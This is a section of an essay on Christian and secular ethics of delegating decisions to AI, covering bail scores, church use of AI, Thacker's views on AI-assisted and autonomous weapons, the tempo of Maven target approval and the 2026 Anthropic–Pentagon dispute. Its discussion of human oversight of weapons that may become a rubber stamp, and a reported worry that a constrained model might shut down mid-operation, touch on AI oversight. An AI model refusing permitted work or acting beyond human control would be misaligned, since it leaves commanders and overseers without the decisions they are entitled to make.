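Daniel's case is easy in one respect, because the score was wrong. Susienka thinks a court would lose something even by handing its decisions to a machine that always reached the same conclusions as human experts. A person facing prison deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for his life and takes it on as their own. She calls this "bearing the moral weight", and an AI system can't do it. A statistical score also describes people who resemble the defendant in a few respects, whereas he deserves a judgment about himself.

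She adds that the people who hand over such decisions also suffer a loss, because they stop practicing moral judgment. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and thinks the public should decide which ones.

Thacker's reasons overlap with hers because both writers appeal to human dignity. In his 2023 essay, he warns business leaders against seeing their neighbors "simply as bits of data". He derives dignity from the image of God, while she leaves its source open, so officials who don't share his faith can still accept her argument.

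Their objections also differ slightly. Article 3 forbids people to hand over their responsibility, so a judge could apparently follow the score every time if she accepted the blame for its mistakes. Susienka would still object, because the judge would be answering for decisions she had never really made. Susienka also doubts that a power to override the machine would help much, since officials are often reluctant to use it. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who fears that officials will become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control.

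Susienka's argument is weaker when the machine is more accurate than the judge. If a good score would have sent Daniel home and a thoughtful judge would have jailed him, he would surely prefer the score. It is probably best to have a judge who takes the score seriously but has the time and authority to disagree with it.

### The ERLC's advice to churches

The 2025 ERLC guide applies similar ideas to church work through twelve hypothetical situations. It allows AI to "augment" a minister's work but never to replace it. A pastor may use AI on a sermon after studying the passage himself, but shouldn't preach one that AI drafted. A church may use AI for routine administration, or for translation if a native speaker reviews the results. The guide strongly discourages a church member from using a chatbot for counseling, because she needs people around her.

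Their reason for the rule on sermons resembles Susienka's point about people who stop practicing judgment. They believe preparing a sermon changes the preacher, so even an excellent AI sermon would deprive him of that change. The guide doesn't discuss bail or credit scores, though one scenario encourages Christians in business and education to ask whether their workplaces *should* use an AI tool, not just whether they can.

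It is not clear how much of the guide Thacker wrote. The cover credits the "ERLC Research Team", and RaShan Frost, the commission's director of research, wrote the foreword. Thacker's name appears only in the reading list, beside *The Age of AI*. He probably contributed, given his job and the guide's close resemblance to his other work. He also promoted the guide in a statement that appeared in The Christian Post's *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons*, but neither that report nor one in the Biblical Recorder names him as an author.

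The Brentwood Statement, which he did draft, is better evidence of his views on delegation. It goes further than Article 3 by condemning some delegation even when the minister accepts responsibility for the result. It describes a minister's relying too heavily on AI or outsourcing his work to it as "an abdication of the responsibility" that God has given him.

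## Which AI weapons does Thacker accept, and does his case for them hold?

Thacker accepts AI that helps soldiers find and hit legitimate targets, and he wants work on it to continue. He has not clearly endorsed weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but he hasn't called for a ban on them. His case is good for software that makes attacks more accurate and leaves people time to judge, but much weaker for weapons whose main advantage is speed.

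### The argument of the 2018 essay

Thacker starts from the protest at Google, which gave up Project Maven and then pledged not to design AI for "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people. In his Christianity Today essay, he credits this respect for life to common grace, the Christian idea that God gives good things, including moral insight, to both believers and unbelievers. He considers killing enemies a grave matter even in a just war, because they too are made in God's image.

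But the same belief leads him to reject the protesters' conclusion. He reasons that if every life is precious, somebody has to defend people under attack, and he cites Isaiah's command to seek justice for the oppressed. He therefore thinks war can be just, and that AI can help soldiers spare the innocent by making missiles and drones more accurate. He admits these tools sometimes fail but considers them more accurate than older weapons.

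He then rules out any weapon that people cannot control or contain, because the just war tradition forbids indiscriminate force. To ask who controls an AI weapon, he borrows a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who divided a combat decision into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. For example, a pilot sees an aircraft, works out whose it is, decides to fire, and fires. Maven helped with the first stage by searching video. Thacker expected machines to take over more of the stages because decisions would have to be made faster than people could make them.

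He also feared that soldiers who never came near their enemies would see them as "blips on a screen". But he concluded that development "should be pursued if we have any hope of defending the oppressed".

The point about accuracy has some support. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes systems that detect civilians and pause an attack when they find a risk. But a more accurate weapon can kill more innocent people if an army uses it more often. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 4% hit the wrong people, for a total of 40 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but the army then carries out 5,000 strikes, it will make 100 mistakes. Thacker compares the accuracy of weapons without considering how many more attacks the more accurate ones make possible.

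### Does he accept fully autonomous weapons?

The essay is slightly ambiguous about whether Thacker accepts autonomous weapons. He recommends "these AI tools" right after asking about "automated weapon systems", which could include autonomous ones. However, all his examples are of better targeting, and he describes passing responsibility to automated systems as shirking. He mentions that 2,400 AI researchers had pledged to oppose fully autonomous weapons, but he neither endorses the pledge nor responds to it.

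Article 10 of the 2019 Statement is firmer about blame. The signers deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI", in the wording the ERLC highlights. According to Word&Way, they also deny that any nation or group has the right to use AI for genocide, terrorism or torture. The denial about culpability doesn't by itself rule out autonomous weapons, because a general who sends one into a city is still to blame for what it does there and so hasn't delegated his culpability.

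The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* quotes Article 10's practical rule, that any lethal action AI conducts or substantially enables "must employ human oversight or review". An officer who watches ten drones and can call them off could count as oversight, and even an inquiry the next morning could count as review. The rule therefore requires less than a human in the loop, and a signer could accept a weapon that picked its own targets under supervision.

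Thacker seems to have gone further in *The Age of AI* (2020). Raymond Stewart, an independent scholar who reviewed the book in 2026, lists fully autonomous weapons among its subjects and reports that Thacker favors developing AI weapons for deterrence. Stewart disagrees with Thacker's "take on autonomous weapons", though he agrees with most of what Thacker says about the distant future. So Thacker firmly supports AI-assisted weapons and probably supports developing more autonomous ones, but supporting their development does not mean approving their use without supervision.

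He also took some comfort from a Pentagon directive that he misread as keeping a human in the loop "at least for the time being". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version in force in 2018 already contained this phrase. A commander can meet the standard by studying the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates alone.

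The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, and it remains department policy. The defense secretary can change it if he notifies Congress within 30 days. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Is the officer who approves a target responsible in more than name?

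Maven has grown much larger since Google left and the software company Palantir took over. Its main product, Maven Smart System, marks possible targets on a screen, suggests which aircraft or other weapons could strike them, and lets a user order the attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent program with its own budget line.

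People still check the software's labels and order the strikes, so Maven keeps a human in the loop. But the pace keeps rising. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of findings by the journalist Katrina Manson. The head of the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency said in a speech covered by Breaking Defense that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

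Suppose an officer has to approve 100 targets an hour. She has 36 seconds for each, if she never takes a break. The same sum for the other rates gives these times:

| Targets | Time for each, one officer | Time for each, ten officers sharing the work |
|---|---|---|
| **100 an hour** | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| **1,000 a day** | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| **5,000 a day** | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |
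| **1,000 an hour** | 4 seconds | 36 seconds |

These figures don't measure what real officers do. Several analysts may examine a target before it reaches her, and many targets never lead to a strike. But the figures do show that control depends on staffing as well as on the rule that a person must approve.

In 36 seconds the officer can confirm that the picture shows a truck and that it isn't near a hospital, but she can't find out who is driving it. This may be acceptable if analysts have already spent an hour on that question, just as a head teacher can sign 100 school reports in an hour because the teachers know the pupils. But if the analysts are rushing too, perhaps nobody has made a judgment about the driver. If the software is wrong about one target in fifty, she has to spot two mistakes an hour among 98 correct answers that look much the same.

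Thacker is right that people remain answerable, but the person who approves the strike may be the wrong one to blame. She is accountable, because she gave the order and must explain it. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had a real chance to notice the mistake and refuse. If she didn't, most of the blame belongs to the commanders who set the pace and decided how many people to give her.

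A former Tomahawk missile operator who now studies Maven at Georgetown University made a similar point at a 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates. In remarks that CSET published, the researcher said a human in the loop may provide accountability only "in the thin sense" that everyone knows whom to blame. Real control also requires training, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside the troops. On this view, a state that won't fund these has already delegated the decision to the machine, whatever its written policy.

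Observers disagree about how much judgment Maven's users still exercise. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without making them worse. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If they spent the time they saved on analysis, human control would improve. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding, and some experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* say that oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. The strike totals can't settle this because they don't measure how long anyone looked at each target.

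Thacker foresaw the problem in 2018, but his only advice was to proceed "with eyes wide open". The CSET researcher suggests a more practical approach, in which software could find evidence more quickly while the soldier kept enough time to weigh it. A program that only answered "yes" or "no" to whether an attack was lawful would be much worse, even if it saved the same amount of time.

This won't work when a weapon has to respond in milliseconds. People can then control it only in advance, by limiting where it operates, for how long, and what it may attack. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a weapon that can attack only enemy tanks, though nobody can predict which tank it will hit or when. The people who launch it know it may behave unexpectedly and choose to impose that risk on any civilians nearby, so he thinks it would be odd to excuse them when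 something goes wrong. His answer to the responsibility gap suits Thacker, since it keeps the blame on people even when they are no longer in the loop.

### The deterrence argument

Thacker's case for building AI weapons as a deterrent rests on the claim that if one country doesn't build them, others will. An air defense that needed a person to approve every shot might lose to a swarm of drones that needed no approval, and a rival who expected to win might then attack. Thacker had made part of this argument in his 2018 essay, warning that the United States might not be able to defend itself against faster and more accurate autonomous weapons.

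The race he expected has begun. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon also wants to bring its scattered drone programs together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

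Stewart finds the argument "too quick", because nobody would reason this way about biological weapons. He wishes Thacker had explained which deterrents are acceptable. The history of biological weapons strengthens his objection. The United States renounced them in 1969 and the Soviet Union went on to develop them secretly in breach of a treaty, yet few people think the United States should have done so too.

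The best reply comes from Thacker's ban on indiscriminate force. Nobody can confine a plague to soldiers, because it also spreads to civilians and perhaps back to the country that released it. A system that shoots down missiles over the sea can be far more selective. A country can also deter a biological attack by threatening to retaliate with conventional weapons, but it may need a fast machine to stop another one. Thacker can therefore accept some AI weapons and reject biological ones without contradicting himself.

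This reply works, but it makes the behavior of rivals much less important. Thacker calls the nuclear bomb indiscriminate even though it is the most famous deterrent, so he can't think that a rival's having a weapon is enough to justify using it. Each AI weapon has to pass the test separately. The missile defense probably passes, but a swarm that searches a city for enemy fighters probably doesn't. Leveringhaus doubts that machines can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian. Machine vision has improved since he wrote that in 2022, but a person's appearance often doesn't reveal whether they are a fighter.

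Deterrence also conflicts with human oversight. If a country builds these weapons because people are too slow, making the weapons wait for people removes the reason for building them. Thacker wants both and doesn't say which should take priority.

### Other Christian positions

The writer for The Gospel Coalition cites Article 10 in calling for a ban, though Article 10 demands only "oversight or review". The writer believes God gave human beings a moral sense for recognizing a real threat, and that no algorithm can have it.

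The engineer Robert Marks takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), he argues that America must build lethal AI because its adversaries are doing so. He would avoid full autonomy where possible but allow it when communications fail or an attack is overwhelming, and he places moral responsibility on the programmer and the user. He also defends the atomic bombing of Japan because he thinks it saved lives overall, which puts him at odds with Thacker.

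Jay Richards, who praised the 2019 Statement in Mind Matters, endorsed Marks's book and wrote of a "moral obligation to develop lethal AI". So two admirers of the Statement reached opposite conclusions about killer robots, which suggests that Article 10 is too loose to guide policy.

Thacker's colleague Andrew T. Walker, a dean at Southern Seminary, draws a clearer line. In his National Review essay *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026), he says AI may identify targets but a human being must authorize every killing. He cites Genesis 9:6, which says that whoever sheds human blood shall have his own shed "by man", and adds that a machine can't feel the weight of taking a life. His rule is stricter than Article 10, since reviewing an attack afterwards would not satisfy it, but it doesn't solve the problem of the officer with 36 seconds.

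Pope Leo XIV also forbids people to entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable" (quoted by the American Catholic bishops in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, USCCB, 2026). He wants a clear chain of human responsibility and international limits on the arms race. He also warns that attacking people without seeing their faces makes it easier to resort to violence. That warning is a good objection to Thacker's argument from accuracy, because a war with fewer accidental deaths may still be one the country would otherwise have avoided.

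### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language abilities, fought partly over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defense but that current AI wasn't reliable enough for them.

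The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

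In February 2025, by contrast, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and CSIS reports that the company has since agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Thacker does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute. Anthropic's position resembles the one in his 2018 essay, since the company helped with military work but would not let its model run a weapon alone. But Amodei's objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough, whereas Thacker would still think it wrong to hand responsibility to a machine even if it never missed.
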